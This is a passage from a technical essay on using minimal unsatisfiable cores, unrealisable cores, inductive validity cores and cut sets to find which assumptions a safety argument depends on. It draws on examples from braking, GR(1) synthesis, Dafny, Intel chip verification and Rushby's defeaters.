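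If we treat each requirement as a whole, the only minimal core contains all three. Fionda and colleagues also test parts of requirements. Their program replaces part of a formula with a new variable, which may be true or false at any step, and checks whether the contradiction remains. It remains if the program replaces either "at least one doctor update" or "at least one nurse check-in" alone. There are therefore two minimal cores, and removing both halves of the first requirement restores consistency. The same technique could help when engineers have merged two sensors into one assumption, which hides the fact that either sensor would be enough.

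The program found a minimal core for 2,123 of 2,150 contradictory formulas, with traces of at most 64 steps and two minutes of computing time per formula. BLACK, an LTL solver that Fionda and colleagues adapted for the comparison, found one for 502.

However, limiting the length of traces can produce false contradictions. Ielo, Mazzotta and colleagues (2024), in *Enumerating Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores of LTLf formulas*, consider two formulas, one requiring a condition to be true five steps from now and the other requiring it to be false then. If traces are only three steps long, neither formula can be satisfied, so each looks like a core by itself. On longer traces, each formula is satisfiable and only the pair is a core. Their enumerator checks each core it finds with a solver that has no length limit, and searches longer traces if the core is satisfiable. A core found at 64 steps needs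 the same check before anyone deletes an assumption because of it.

### A counterexample and no core

Suppose the engineers remove A7, withdraw A3 because nobody can vouch for the camera, and cut the radar's range in A5 to 25 m. The car may need 30 m to stop. The solver returns "sat" with a counterexample: a speed of 15 m/s, a deceleration of 5 m/s², a delay of 0.5 s and detection at 25 m. The car travels 7.5 m before braking, has 17.5 m left, and hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s.

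A failed proof has no core, but a core can still help explain the counterexample. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) uses cores and correction sets to explain why a particular trace satisfies or violates a formula. For the braking counterexample, an engineer could fix each of its values and use the solver to check whether the claim can still be true. The solver returns "unsat", and the minimal core contains the speed, the deceleration, the delay and the two sensors' detection distances, but not visibility. The core shows which facts about this crash mattered, though it doesn't show what to add to the argument.

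### Searching for a missing assumption

Finding a premise that would make a conclusion follow is a form of abduction. Given the facts F, the assumptions A and the claim P, the task is to find a formula H such that F ∪ A ∪ {H} is satisfiable and P follows from it. (The explanations of traces in the previous paragraph are also called "abductive", but they add no assumption.) Several simple additions would repair the braking proof:

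| Added assumption | Longest stopping distance | Shortest detection distance |
|---|---|---|
| The camera detects the obstacle at 31 m or more | 30 m | 31 m |
| The speed is at most 13 m/s | 23.4 m | 25 m |
| The brakes decelerate the car by at least 7 m/s² | 23.6 m | 25 m |
| The delay is at most 0.1 s | 24 m | 25 m |

All four assumptions work equally well logically, but they differ in how the team can justify them. The team can make the second one true by limiting the car's speed. Better brakes or faster electronics might make the third and fourth true. The first is about a neural network and is already either true or false, so only evidence about the network can support it. It is also the easiest to add carelessly, because nobody specified the camera and so nothing else in the file can contradict it. Methods exist for generating such an assumption about a network's outputs, but finding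 one with a solver shows only that, if true, it would be enough for the proof.

The requirement that everything be satisfiable rules out answers such as "the speed is at least 20 m/s", which repairs the proof by contradicting A1, but it still allows unhelpful answers. The least demanding H is always "if the facts and assumptions hold, so does the claim", which restates what the engineers were trying to prove. A useful search therefore has to restrict the form of H, and the restriction partly determines which assumption the search finds.

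### Requirements that no controller can meet

So far the car's controller has been fixed, but in reactive synthesis a program builds it from a specification, which consists of assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the controller must meet. The specification is realisable if some controller meets the guarantees in every environment that satisfies the assumptions. Most of the work below uses GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1, a fragment of LTL with rules about the starting state, rules about each step, and conditions that must hold infinitely often. GR(1) has much faster synthesis algorithms than full LTL, for which synthesis takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

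A specification can be satisfiable and still unrealisable. Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014), in *Unsynthesizable Cores*, describe a robot that starts at one end of a corridor and must reach a goal at the other. It must keep its camera on and must not enter one region while it senses a person. The robot can meet all these requirements if, for instance, nobody is there. But the assumptions also allow an environment in which the robot always senses a person, and then it can never reach the goal. An ordinary satisfiability check misses this problem because it needs only one environment in which the robot meets the requirements, whereas realisability requires the robot to be able to meet them in every environment that the assumptions allow.

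An unrealisable core is a minimal set of *guarantees* that no controller can meet under the stated assumptions. In the corridor example, the camera rule is not in the core. Adding guarantees can't make an unrealisable specification realisable, so the methods for finding minimal unsatisfiable subsets also work here, with a realisability check in place of the satisfiability check. Adding assumptions can make the specification realisable, because the controller then has fewer environments to handle.

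*Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* (Maoz and Shalom, 2021) gives the example of a lift that serves three floors. The lift starts on the first floor, must not move up when there are no requests, and must visit every floor infinitely often. If nobody presses a button, it can never leave the first floor. The full specification has six unrealisable cores, and the rule against moving up without a request is the only guarantee that appears in all of them. It is therefore the only guarantee that the engineers could weaken on its own to make the specification realisable. They could also keep the guarantees as they are and add the assumption that people keep pressing buttons.

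Maoz and Shalom's algorithm, Punch, finds all the cores of a specification. They tested it on 40 unrealisable specifications for Lego robots, written by undergraduates with no previous experience of LTL. Twenty-eight had more than one core, and five had at least 50. Experienced engineers might write specifications with fewer cores, but an engineer who stops at the first core will often miss other reasons why a specification fails. Maoz and Shalom point out that Punch can also find minimal sets of *assumptions* that are enough for realisability. For a safety team, such a set is the closer counterpart of a minimal core, because it shows which assumptions about the environment the controller needs.

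They also found that the reported core can be wrong. Software often translates a convenient construct into several simpler rules. If the minimiser treats those extra rules as fixed background, the core can leave out one that is essential to the failure. In their example, removing the rule that a certain variable starts out false makes the specification realisable, but the faulty method never reports that rule. Their own method tracks the extra rules, so its core includes the missing one.

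### Controllers that break their own assumptions

A realisable specification can have a problem much like vacuity in a proof. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare it to a football coach who promises to win if no player gets injured, and then injures a player. In their example, the environment must send infinitely many requests but not repeat a request before receiving a grant. The controller must grant each request at the next step. A controller that never grants anything leaves the environment unable to satisfy both assumptions, so the statement "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold" is true.

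The consistency check described earlier would not catch this, because the assumptions can both hold if the controller behaves well. GR(1) synthesis commonly uses a stricter reading of "if", which stops a controller from breaking a step-by-step guarantee before the environment has broken a step-by-step assumption. This rules out the trick in the example, but the trick works again if the guarantee requires only that a grant *eventually* follow.

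Ehlers and Raman (2014), in *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*, propose a test for whether a controller can force an assumption to fail. They add a guarantee that nothing can meet, so if the controller can still win from some position, it must do so by violating an assumption. In a scenario with two robots, the test showed that the controlled robot could trap the other, breaking the assumption that the other would eventually move out of the way. Ehlers and Raman changed the assumption so that it no longer applied in the top row, where the trapping happened. The specification remained realisable, and the controller could no longer force a violation from any position.

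### Refining the assumptions of a GR(1) specification

When a specification is unrealisable, the synthesis program can produce a counterstrategy, which is a strategy for the environment that makes every controller violate the specification. Assumption refinement uses counterstrategies to search for missing assumptions. The program generates several candidate assumptions that each rule out the current counterstrategy, adds each one in turn, and checks again. If the specification is still unrealisable, the program uses a new counterstrategy to generate more candidates.

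Adding assumptions one at a time can leave some that are no longer needed. *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (Cavezza, Alrajeh and György, 2019) describes a controller that must grant access to valid data infinitely often, while the environment can send a "clear" signal that makes the data invalid. The search first adds the assumption that "clear" is off infinitely often, which isn't enough. It then adds the assumption that "clear" is off at the step after any step with invalid data, which is enough without the first. The paper's algorithm records which counterstrategies each assumption rules out, and drops an assumption if the others rule out all the same counterstrategies.

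Cavezza and colleagues compared their search with an older one that never drops assumptions. They ran theirs for 24 hours on each of six case studies, three based on a communication protocol for chips and three on robots. For a robot that sorts Lego pieces by colour, the older search's solutions had between three and six assumptions, while each of the new search's 22 solutions had only one. The new search usually found fewer solutions, and on the largest version of the chip protocol it found none, while the older one found ten. A hybrid of the two searches found three solutions for that version, and one of these was contained in each of the older search's ten.

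For a self-balancing robot, the older search produced 896 usable solutions and 401 contradictory sets of assumptions. The new search produced 483 usable solutions and 173 contradictory sets. A contradictory set makes any specification realisable, so the program has to run a separate satisfiability check before accepting a solution.

A solution that passes this check may still be false. For one version of the chip protocol, the search found that it was enough to add one assumption, that whenever the bus is not ready, it will be ready at the next step. Whether a real bus behaves this way depends on the hardware, which the search does not examine.

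### After an assumption fails

Sometimes engineers learn that an assumption is false only after the system is in use. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) presents a program that takes a realisable specification and a recorded trace that violates the specification's assumptions. The program weakens the violated assumptions until they allow the trace, and weakens the guarantees only if necessary.

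Their main example is an arbiter that shares a chip's communication bus between two devices. It must eventually grant each device's requests, never grant both at once, and grant nothing while it is inactive. The original specification assumes that the arbiter is always active, but somebody then observes it inactive. An earlier repair method deleted this assumption along with the guarantee that an inactive arbiter grants nothing. Assuming instead that the arbiter always eventually becomes active again would keep every guarantee. In the braking example, if fog cut the camera's range to 40 m, the engineers could likewise change A3 from 50 m to 40 m and keep both the camera and the proof.

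Georgescu and colleagues compared their program with a baseline that only deletes formulas. Their program kept all the original guarantees in all five case studies, whereas the baseline weakened them in three. The search took a lot of computation. For a mine pump controller, the program went through 3,762 realisable and 809 unrealisable specifications before selecting one. Georgescu and colleagues consider the method too slow to use while a system is running, so engineers would have to predict failures and prepare the weaker specifications in advance.

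When several repairs keep the same guarantees, the program chooses the one with the *strongest* assumptions. Researchers working on robustness usually prefer the weakest, so that the controller works in as many environments as possible. Georgescu and colleagues want to stay close to the original specification, partly because removing too much from the assumptions can needlessly weaken the guarantees later. But the recorded trace only shows that the old assumption was false, and gives little reason to believe the new one. No recording could refute the arbiter's new assumption, because it is an "eventually" condition. As Bloem and colleagues note, a violation of such a condition can't be detected at any point in time, because the event might still happen later. Georgescu and colleagues also warn that engineers may write assumptions mainly to make a controller possible, and not to describe the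 environment it will run in.

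## Cores in model checking and program verification

The braking argument is a single calculation, but most safety-critical software runs in a loop, and its safety properties must hold at every step, however long it runs. Computer scientists have extended minimal cores to such proofs and tested the resulting methods on hundreds of models, several large programs and Intel's chips. In nearly all of this work, somebody had already written down what every part of the system does, so this is the easiest setting for finding what a proof depends on.

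### Proofs about every reachable state

A model checker is a program that tries to decide whether a model of a system has a given property. In the model, a formula I describes the states in which the system can start, and a formula T links each state to the states that can follow it. A state is reachable if some sequence of steps leads to it from a starting state. A safety property P holds if it is true in every reachable state.

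A system can have infinitely many reachable states, so model checkers usually prove P by induction. A solver checks two things:

- P is true in every starting state.
- If P is true in a state, it is also true in every state that can follow.

The second check can fail even if P holds. Suppose a car has an override that, at each step, takes the position its switch had one step earlier. The switch and the override both start off, and the switch never moves, so the override never comes on. But the second check covers every state in which the override is off, including states the car can never reach, in which the switch is on. From those states the override comes on at the next step, so the check fails.

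One remedy is k-induction, in which the solver assumes P holds for k steps in a row and checks that P holds at the next step. It also checks that P holds for the first k steps. With k = 2, the proof about the override succeeds. If the override is off at two steps in a row, the switch was off at the first of them and has stayed off, so the override is off at the third step too.

The other remedy is to add an invariant, a further property that holds in every reachable state. The invariant "the switch is off" is enough here, because it and the original property together pass the ordinary check. Property-directed reachability (PDR, also known as IC3) searches for such invariants automatically.

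### From a proof to a core

*Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties* (Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen, 2016) treats T as a list of parts joined by "and". An inductive validity core is a subset of those parts that is enough to prove P for every reachable state. It is minimal if no proper subset is enough. Removing a part never makes a reachable state unreachable, so monotonicity holds as it does for ordinary cores.

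The simplest algorithm is deletion, which removes each part in turn and reruns the model checker. Each run may be slow, and some may never finish. Ghassabani and colleagues therefore reuse the proof they already have, which consists of a value of k and a set of invariants.

Suppose the car also has a counter that runs from 0 to 10 and starts again. The model checker has proved the override property using two invariants, "the switch is off" and "the counter is at most 10". The algorithm then takes three steps:

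1. It finds the smallest k for which the proof works, starting from 1, because queries with a large k are slow. Here k = 1 is enough.
2. It reduces the invariants. The solver finds which invariants the property needs, then which invariants those need, and so on until there is nothing to add. The override property needs only "the switch is off", so the algorithm drops the invariant about the counter.
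3. It reduces the parts of the model. Each part gets a selector variable, and the solver finds a minimal set of parts that proves the property and the remaining invariants. Here these are the rules for the override and the switch.

Without the second step, the core would also include the counter's rule, which is needed only to prove an invariant that the property doesn't use. Sets of invariants are awkward to reduce because adding an invariant gives the solver more to assume but also more to prove, so the problem is not monotone.

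The resulting core may not be minimal. The second step can keep an invariant that isn't needed to prove the property. The algorithm also never searches for new invariants, which might allow a different proof that needs fewer parts of the model.

### Why minimality is hard to decide

A safety team can use k + 1 solver queries to check that an ordinary core of k assumptions is minimal. For an inductive core, each of those queries is a model-checking problem. Ghassabani and colleagues prove that checking minimality is, in general, at least as hard as model checking, by showing how to turn any model-checking problem into a question about whether a core is minimal.

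Take a system T and a property P, and suppose nobody knows whether P holds in every reachable state. Add two new true-or-false variables, x and y, with x false at the start, and build a model from two parts:

- If x is true at the next step, so is y.
- The system follows T, and if y is true at the next step, so is P.

The property to prove is "if x is true, so is P". The two parts together prove it, because x implies y and y implies P. The first part can't prove it alone, because it doesn't contain P. The second part can prove it alone only if P always holds in T, because without the first part x can be true while y is false. So the core with both parts is minimal exactly when P does not always hold in T.

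A program that could always recognise a minimal core could solve any model-checking problem, and no program can do that for infinite-state systems in general. In practice, a tool may run out of time while checking whether a part can be removed. The engineers then don't know whether the proof needs that part or the tool failed to find a proof without it.

### Replacing a part with anything

Ghassabani and colleagues built their algorithm into JKind, a model checker for the Lustre language. Each part of a Lustre model is an equation that defines one variable. Dropping the equation turns that variable into an input, which can take any value at every step. Engineers can therefore replace a part outside the core with anything that produces values of the same type, and the property will still hold.

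One of their examples is a filter with three equations. The first computes a number a from the current input and the filter's previous output, using some function f. The second sets b to the absolute value of a. The third adds b to the previous output to get the new output y, which starts at zero. The property to prove is that y is never negative. If the previous output was not negative, adding b cannot make it negative, because b is an absolute value. This proof uses the equations for b and y but not the one for a, so f can be anything, including a neural network.

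Static slicing, an older technique, keeps every equation that could influence the variable of interest. It would keep f, because changing f changes y. The core is more informative because it shows that no change to f can make y *negative*.

For a system with a learned component, this is the best result the method can give, because the property can be proved without specifying the component. In the braking example, the core {A1, A2, A4, A5} contains the radar but not the camera. The car brakes when either sensor first detects an obstacle, so it will stop in time whatever distance the camera reports. The result covers only this property, so it doesn't rule out a camera that makes the car useless by reporting obstacles everywhere.

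Engineers can replace everything outside one core at once, but they cannot combine replacements that rely on different cores. One braking core leaves out the camera and the other leaves out the radar, and the proof fails if both sensors can report arbitrary values. A replacement must also affect the system only through its variable in the model. The proof doesn't cover a faulty camera that overheats the computer controlling the brakes.

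### How close the cheap cores are to minimal

Ghassabani and colleagues started with 700 existing Lustre models and added 81 larger ones, from sources that included avionics and medical devices. They set aside 295 models whose property was false and 10 that JKind could not decide, leaving 476. They tried four SMT solvers, with k-induction, PDR or both in parallel, and allowed an hour for each analysis.

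Computing a core added an average of 17% to the proof time with the solver Z3 and 52% with Yices. Using deletion afterwards to guarantee that the core was minimal took far longer. It added about 3,190% with Z3, making the whole process about 33 times as long as the proof, and it timed out on nine of the larger models.

The quickly computed cores were on average 21% larger than the guaranteed minimal ones. That is a modest excess for an engineer who wants a list of things to check, but the worst core was 725% larger, so nearly nine-tenths of its parts were unnecessary. An engineer who sees only the quickly computed core can't tell whether its excess is small or large. Static slices were on average about five times the size of the quickly computed cores.

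Different solvers and proof methods usually led to similar cores. Ghassabani and colleagues measured the difference between two cores as the share of their combined parts that appeared in only one of them. The average was 2.6%, but the maximum was 88%. For at least one model, then, the parts the proof seemed to rest on depended largely on the choice of solver or proof method.

### Finding all the minimal inductive cores

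*Efficient Generation of All Minimal Inductive Validity Cores*, a follow-up by the same researchers, Ghassabani, Whalen and Gacek, adapts MARCO by using a model checker where the original uses a solver. In its example, an aircraft has two altimeters, and a switch turns on a device if either one reads below a threshold altitude. The property to be proved is that the device is on whenever both altimeters read below the threshold. This property has two minimal cores, one for each altimeter, much as the braking argument has one for each sensor.

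If the model checker times out, the algorithm treats the parts it was testing as insufficient and warns that the results may be approximate. This happened for only 15 of 475 models. Finding all the cores added 31.3 times the proof time on average, compared with 18.8 times for one guaranteed minimal core. Much of this time went to starting the solver repeatedly on small models. For models that took at least a second to analyse, the figure for all cores fell to 9.7 times.

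Of the 475 models, 394 had only one minimal core, so for most of them, finding a single core meant finding them all. In 12 cases, the complete search found a smaller core than the search for a single one, and in one of these the smaller core had 5 parts instead of 30.

The method works less well on hardware. Berryhill and Veneris, in *Chasing Minimal Inductive Validity Cores in Hardware Model Checking*, treat each logic gate as a part and replace the output of a removed gate with a free input. They ran their best algorithms on 181 safe circuits from a 2017 competition, with 15 minutes for each circuit. No algorithm found a minimal core for 117 of the circuits, and three of the others had over 1,000 each. The competition chose difficult circuits, and a gate is a much smaller unit than an equation, so a safety argument with a few dozen assumptions should be easier. One algorithm, which first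 collected correction sets of up to three gates, found 6,907 minimal cores across 49 circuits. Another, which started from the largest sets of gates, found only 1,866, but across 61 circuits. An engineer who wants one core quickly should therefore use different settings from one who wants as many as possible.

Later work has improved the search, but the basic difficulty remains. In *Inductive Validity Cores*, Ghassabani (2018) tested an algorithm called Grow-Shrink on 33 models with very many cores. Within the time limit, it found 55% more cores on average than a version of MARCO did. Curriculum proof repair, a recent approach to fixing broken proofs, involves a similar search. *Curriculum proof repair with learned counterexamples* (2026) treats complete enumeration as intractable and samples within a fixed budget of verifier calls.

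Ghassabani also measured how often the parts that belong to every minimal core are enough to prove the property. In 290 of 660 models, they were not. We should expect this whenever there is more than one minimal core, because each core also needs some of the interchangeable parts. In such cases, a team that verified only its necessary assumptions would not have verified enough to support the claim.

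### What missing parts can reveal

A core can expose a mistake by omitting something that should matter. In a longer version of the altitude-switch example, Ghassabani added a property about when the device must be off. The property mentioned the upper altitude limit, but the cores left out all the equations for that limit. The property required the device to be off if both altimeters were above the limit *and* a pilot or another system had inhibited the switch, but the *and* should have been *or*. The model satisfied the mistaken property, so a proof alone would not have revealed the error.

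The opposite result can be misleading. A third property described what happens between the two altitude limits, and its proof needed every equation in the model, so by this measure the specification was complete even without the other two properties. The gap didn't show because each equation contained several cases and the proof needed only some of them. Splitting the equations would have exposed it, but on some models splitting made the analysis take tens of hours. An engineer who finds that a safety argument uses all its assumptions should therefore check whether any of them combine several conditions.

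Ghassabani also examined proofs that cover only a limited number of steps, which engineers sometimes settle for when induction fails. Suppose one counter starts at 0 and another at 6, both count upwards, and the property is that the first is below 5 or the second is above 5. Either counter is enough to prove the property for the first few steps, but only the second is enough after that. A short proof would therefore wrongly suggest that the first counter could always replace the second. In the experiments, cores from proofs of up to ten steps matched a minimal inductive core in 474 of 660 models, so they are only a reasonable first guess.

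### Which failures break the property

Safety engineers often ask which component failures would together make a system unsafe. A minimal set of such failures is called a minimal cut set. If a failed component can do anything, the minimal cut sets are the correction sets of the proof, so engineers can derive them from the minimal cores by hitting-set duality. Stewart and colleagues (2021) did this for inductive validity cores, but they had to find all the cores before they could obtain any cut set.

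In *Finding Locally Smallest Cut Sets using Max-SMT*, Larraz and Tinelli search for a small cut set directly. They give each possible fault a true-or-false flag and run the model checker with every fault allowed. If it finds a counterexample, a second solver looks for one of the same length with as few faults as possible. Designers can also describe a specific fault, such as a sensor that sticks at one value. The result is less pessimistic than if the sensor could report anything, but it depends on the designers having thought of the right faults.

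One example is an aircraft that must stay below a maximum altitude. It has three altimeters, and a component called a triplex voter averages the two closest readings. The designers expected the aircraft to survive the failure of one altimeter, but the analysis found a cut set with only one member, which meant that a single bad altimeter could take the aircraft above the limit.

For example, suppose a working altimeter is accurate to within 10 m and the aircraft is at 1,000 m. One working altimeter reads 1,010 m, the other reads 990 m, and the broken one reads 971 m. The closest pair is 990 and 971, so the voter reports their average, 980.5 m. This is almost 20 m too low, but the controller allowed for an error of only 10 m. Larraz and Tinelli fixed the design by doubling that allowance, and the smallest cut set then had two altimeters.

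Before the fix, the proof needed all three assumptions about altimeters, but afterward any two were enough. Counting the sensors would not have revealed this change. I think it is the best example in this literature of why engineers should identify dependencies from the proof rather than the architecture diagram.

In tests on 486 models, the quick method was 5.6 times faster on average than a search guaranteed to find a smallest cut set, and it found a smallest one in 434 of the 436 cases where both methods found a cut set. Larraz and Tinelli warn that this was an easy test. In most of the models, almost any single failure broke the property, so it was hard to miss a smallest cut set.

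### Labels in Dafny programs

Model checkers usually analyse a whole system at once, whereas program verifiers such as Dafny work on one method at a time and rely on contracts that state what each method requires and guarantees. In *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, Tomb and Joshi (2025) used cores to find which statements these proofs depend on.

Dafny translates a program into a simpler language, Boogie, in which every statement eventually becomes either an assumption or an assertion. Boogie turns these into a formula called a verification condition, which is always true if the program meets its specification. Tomb and Joshi gave every assumption and assertion a label, which is a selector variable inside that formula. Without its label, an assumption has no effect. An assertion without its label becomes impossible to prove, unless the assumptions before it contradict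 each other or the program can never reach it. The solver returns a core of labels, and what is missing from it has a different meaning for each kind of statement:

- If an assertion's label is missing, the proof is vacuous.
- If an assumption's label is missing, the proof doesn't need the assumption.
- If an assignment's label is missing, either the specification doesn't constrain that line of code or the program never reaches it.

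In one of the paper's examples, a search function has a contract but no code yet. The contract guarantees a position strictly between two given positions, and the caller passes 0 and 1. No whole number lies between them, so the guarantee is a contradiction, and Dafny could then prove that a list containing only 42 and 43 contains 45. With labels, Dafny warns that the proof used contradictory assumptions. In another example, a binary search requires a sorted list, but the only thing to prove is that the search never looks outside the list. Dafny warns that this proof doesn't need the list to be sorted.

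Tomb and Joshi tested the method on four code bases: two cryptographic libraries from Amazon Web Services (AWS), a private project, and Dafny's standard library.

| Code base | Goals | Change in mean time per query | Change in median time | Failed proofs without labels | Failed proofs with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Encryption SDK | 2,122 | +40% | +1% | 2 | 4 |
| AWS Material Providers Library | 4,981 | +66% | +3% | 1 | 2 |
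| Private project | 11,042 | +73% | −4% | 3 | 15 |
| Dafny standard library | 4,647 | +20% | +6% | 0 | 7 |

The means are much higher than the medians because a few very hard queries account for most of the extra time. When Tomb and Joshi left out the fastest 1% and slowest 1% of queries, the mean rose by only 3% to 9%. Dafny's announcement of the feature had put the extra time at about 30%.

The failed proofs are a more serious problem. They rose from 6 to 28 across the four code bases. Labels don't change what is provable, but they change the solver's search, so a proof that only just succeeded without them may fail. Tomb and Joshi repeated the test five times on two of the code bases, with random changes to names, ordering and the solver's seed. Failures rose from 18 to 85 on the private project and from 13 to 42 on the standard library. A safety team should therefore keep the original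 proof and run the dependence analysis separately, so that it still has the proof if the analysis fails.

### What the Dafny warnings found

The analysis produced about 700 warnings, which Tomb and Joshi sorted by cause.

| Cause of warning | Encryption SDK | Providers Library | Private project | Standard library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant assumption | 24 | 164 | 23 | 59 |
| Redundant assertion | 11 | 30 | 25 | 201 |
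| Deliberate "assume false" | 0 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Intentional proof by contradiction | 2 | 15 | 0 | 14 |
| Contradiction in Dafny's axioms | 0 | 69 | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible case in a proof or specification | 0 | 13 | 20 | 7 |
| Redundant runtime test | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Dead code | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

About three-quarters of the warnings concern redundant assumptions or assertions. Removing these makes a program easier to maintain, but their presence doesn't usually mean that anyone believed something false. Developers can reasonably write "assume false" to skip a difficult proof during development, since anything follows from a false assumption, but it is alarming to find one in a finished safety argument.

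The 69 warnings about Dafny's axioms are the most important. Dafny adds background axioms to every proof, and those about newly created objects in memory contradicted each other. Dafny's developers have since fixed them. Only statements in the program were labeled, not the axioms, so no core could have identified the faulty axioms. The contradiction was discovered because the solver had completed proofs without using the labels of the assertions it was supposed to prove. Safety teams therefore have a good reason to label the claim as well as the assumptions, because a core that omits the claim's label can reveal an error in the background constraints.

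Tomb and Joshi compared their method with smoke testing, which inserts "assert false" at various points in a program and checks whether the verifier can prove it. On the private project, smoke testing took about 30% longer and gave 2,897 warnings, while their method gave 78. Smoke testing also can't detect unnecessary assumptions.

### Why a warning can be missing

Dafny warns about what a core leaves out, so any unnecessary label in the core can hide a problem. Dafny won't report an assumption as redundant if the solver used it without needing it, and it won't report a proof as vacuous if the solver used the label of an assertion that would have followed from a contradiction anyway. Tomb and Joshi write that they have not seen non-minimal cores cause trouble in practice, but they have not measured how far from minimal the cores are.

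Minimising the cores would help, but even a minimal core can fail to reveal a contradiction, as happened with A2 and A7. The team therefore still needs the separate consistency check.

How much non-minimality matters depends on what the engineers use the core for. If they use it as a list of assumptions to verify, extra members only take more time to check, but extra members can hide mistakes from engineers who use the core to find them.

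A warning can also be misleading. Some solvers use a general rule only when an expression of a certain shape appears in the problem, so programmers may add an assertion just to supply that expression. Dafny reports the assertion as redundant because the conclusion follows without it, but if the programmer deletes it, the solver may no longer find the proof.

### Smart contracts and chips

Certora sells a verifier for smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. Its *Coverage Info* documentation describes a feature that looks for a minimal subset of the commands in a contract and its specification that matter for a proof, and colours each line by whether the proof uses it. In one example, a rule assumes that two addresses are different, calls a function, and asserts that the resulting address differs from at least one of them. No address can equal two different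 ones, so the rule is true whatever the function does, and the tool marks the function call as irrelevant. The faster of the tool's two modes can mark a command as relevant when the proof doesn't need it, or as irrelevant when it does. Compilation also loses some links between the original code and the formulas, so some lines have no colour.

Intel's chip designers used cores for a purpose much closer to that of a safety case. To prove that two versions of a circuit are equivalent, they check one slice at a time under assumptions about its surroundings, which somebody must later prove. In *Designers Work Less with Quality Formal Equivalence Checking*, Cohen, Gordon and colleagues measured how much of this later work cores could save.

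Cohen and colleagues first compared minimal cores with Intel's previous method, which started with no assumptions and added some whenever the proof failed. On 22 blocks of a microprocessor, minimisation took a similar amount of time and in most cases left about half as many assumptions. They then tested cores for the later stage, in which designers prove the assumptions. Four blocks had between 10,431 and 31,101 assumptions each. A core taken straight from the solver reduced these to about a fifth, and minimisation reduced them to about a twentieth but took up to 40 hours. For this stage they chose the faster method, using the solver's core without minimising it.

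The proof of one assumption usually relies on others, which need proofs of their own. Intel counted a property as proved only if everything it relied on, directly or indirectly, was also proved. On three blocks, using cores allowed an additional 36% of the properties to pass, because fewer properties depended on an assumption that had failed. If an assumption in a safety case turns out to be false, cores could similarly show the team which claims actually relied on it, so the team can keep the rest.

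Cohen and colleagues also cite an Intel processor project whose first chips did not work when they came back from the factory, because an engineer had missed a failed assumption. A core would have helped only by shortening the list of assumptions, since somebody still had to check each one. Intel's engineers could prove an assumption about one slice because it described the circuits that feed into that slice, and they had the design of those circuits. If a core contains A3, the safety team has to examine the camera network, for which no such design exists.

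## Writing a safety case so that a solver can analyse it

Intel's engineers could extract cores because their assumptions were already formulas about circuits. A safety case usually starts as prose, and Rushby describes a typical one as thousands of pages of documents, diagrams, analyses and tests. Somebody has to express its argument in logic before a solver can return a core, and how they do so determines which premises a core can contain.

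### From prose to formulas

In most safety cases, a claim rests on sub-claims, which rest on further sub-claims or on evidence. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes a simple way to translate this structure into logic. Each claim becomes a true-or-false variable, and each step of the argument becomes an implication that if the sub-claims are true, so is the claim above them. Evidence and assumptions become facts. An engineer can then add the negated top claim and run the usual refutation query.

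This translation keeps the argument's structure but not its content, so its cores may reveal very little. If every claim has only one set of sub-claims, the single minimal core contains every fact and every step that leads to the top claim, which anyone could see from the diagram. Cores are more useful if some claims have alternative lines of support, or if the formulas encode the claims' content. In the braking example, the arithmetic shows that the visibility assumption is unused.

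A formal proof assumes its premises, so a safety case that uses one must also justify them and show that the proved formula expresses the intended claim. *Mechanised Assurance Cases with Integrated Formal Methods in Isabelle* (2019) separates these tasks in a case for Tokeneer, a system that controls entry to a secure area. The case divides the claim that Tokeneer meets a requirement into three: the formal model is valid, the formal requirement matches the informal one, and the model satisfies the formal requirement. The proof assistant Isabelle checks only the third. The first two usually rest on an informal account of how the engineers worked.

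### A switch for every premise

Rushby proposed in 2013 that each premise p should become ¬d → p, where d is a "defeater". The premise applies as usual until a reviewer sets d to true. It then has no effect, and the reviewer can rerun the proof to see whether it still succeeds.

A defeater is a selector variable with the sign reversed, so core extraction works directly. A core is a set of premises that prove the claim while their defeaters are off, and a correction set is a minimal set of defeaters that breaks the proof when they are all on. Rushby mentions that Yices, his group's SMT solver, can produce unsatisfiable cores, but in his example he turns defeaters on and off by hand.

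The example concerns a control system with three hazards, H1, H2 and H3. Formal verification shows that the engineers have eliminated H1. Fault-tree analysis, which traces how component failures combine, puts the probability of the catastrophic hazard H2 below one in a million per year, and that of the major hazard H3 below one in a thousand. The prose version also includes the integrity levels to which the developers built the primary and secondary protection systems (4 and 2 respectively), but not how these levels affect the hazards. Rushby noticed this gap as soon as he started to formalise the argument, and filled it with a rule that links integrity levels to hazards.

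The solver can now prove that the system is safe. Rushby then imagines reviewers who worry that H2 and H3 might occur together, so the developers add a joint hazard, H23, and an argument for why the system handles it. When the reviewers doubt that argument, the developers add another, based on experience with a similar system. The premises are then:

| Label | Premise |
|---|---|
| R1 | The system handles H1. |
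| R2 | H2 is catastrophic, and the protection against it meets level 4. |
| R3 | H3 is major, and the protection against it meets level 2. |
| R4 | Level 4 is enough for a catastrophic hazard, and level 2 for a major one. |
| R5 | H1, H2, H3 and H23 are all the hazards. |
| R6 | H23 is catastrophic. |
| R7 | A system that handles H2 and H3 also handles H23. |
| R8 | Another system handled a similar hazard in a similar context. |
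| R9 | If R8 is true, this system handles H23. |

The background contains the rule that a system is safe if it handles all its hazards. With every defeater off, the minimal cores are {R1, R2, R3, R4, R5, R7} and {R1, R2, R3, R4, R5, R8, R9}. Each of R1 to R5 is a correction set by itself, and the other correction sets are {R7, R8} and {R7, R9}.

R6 is in neither core. R4 would use H23's severity only if somebody also stated an integrity level for H23, and nobody does, so the proof would be the same if H23 were minor. Reviewers who raised H23 because it might be catastrophic would want to know that, and they could easily miss it if they turned defeaters on and off by hand.

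### Two flawed arguments together

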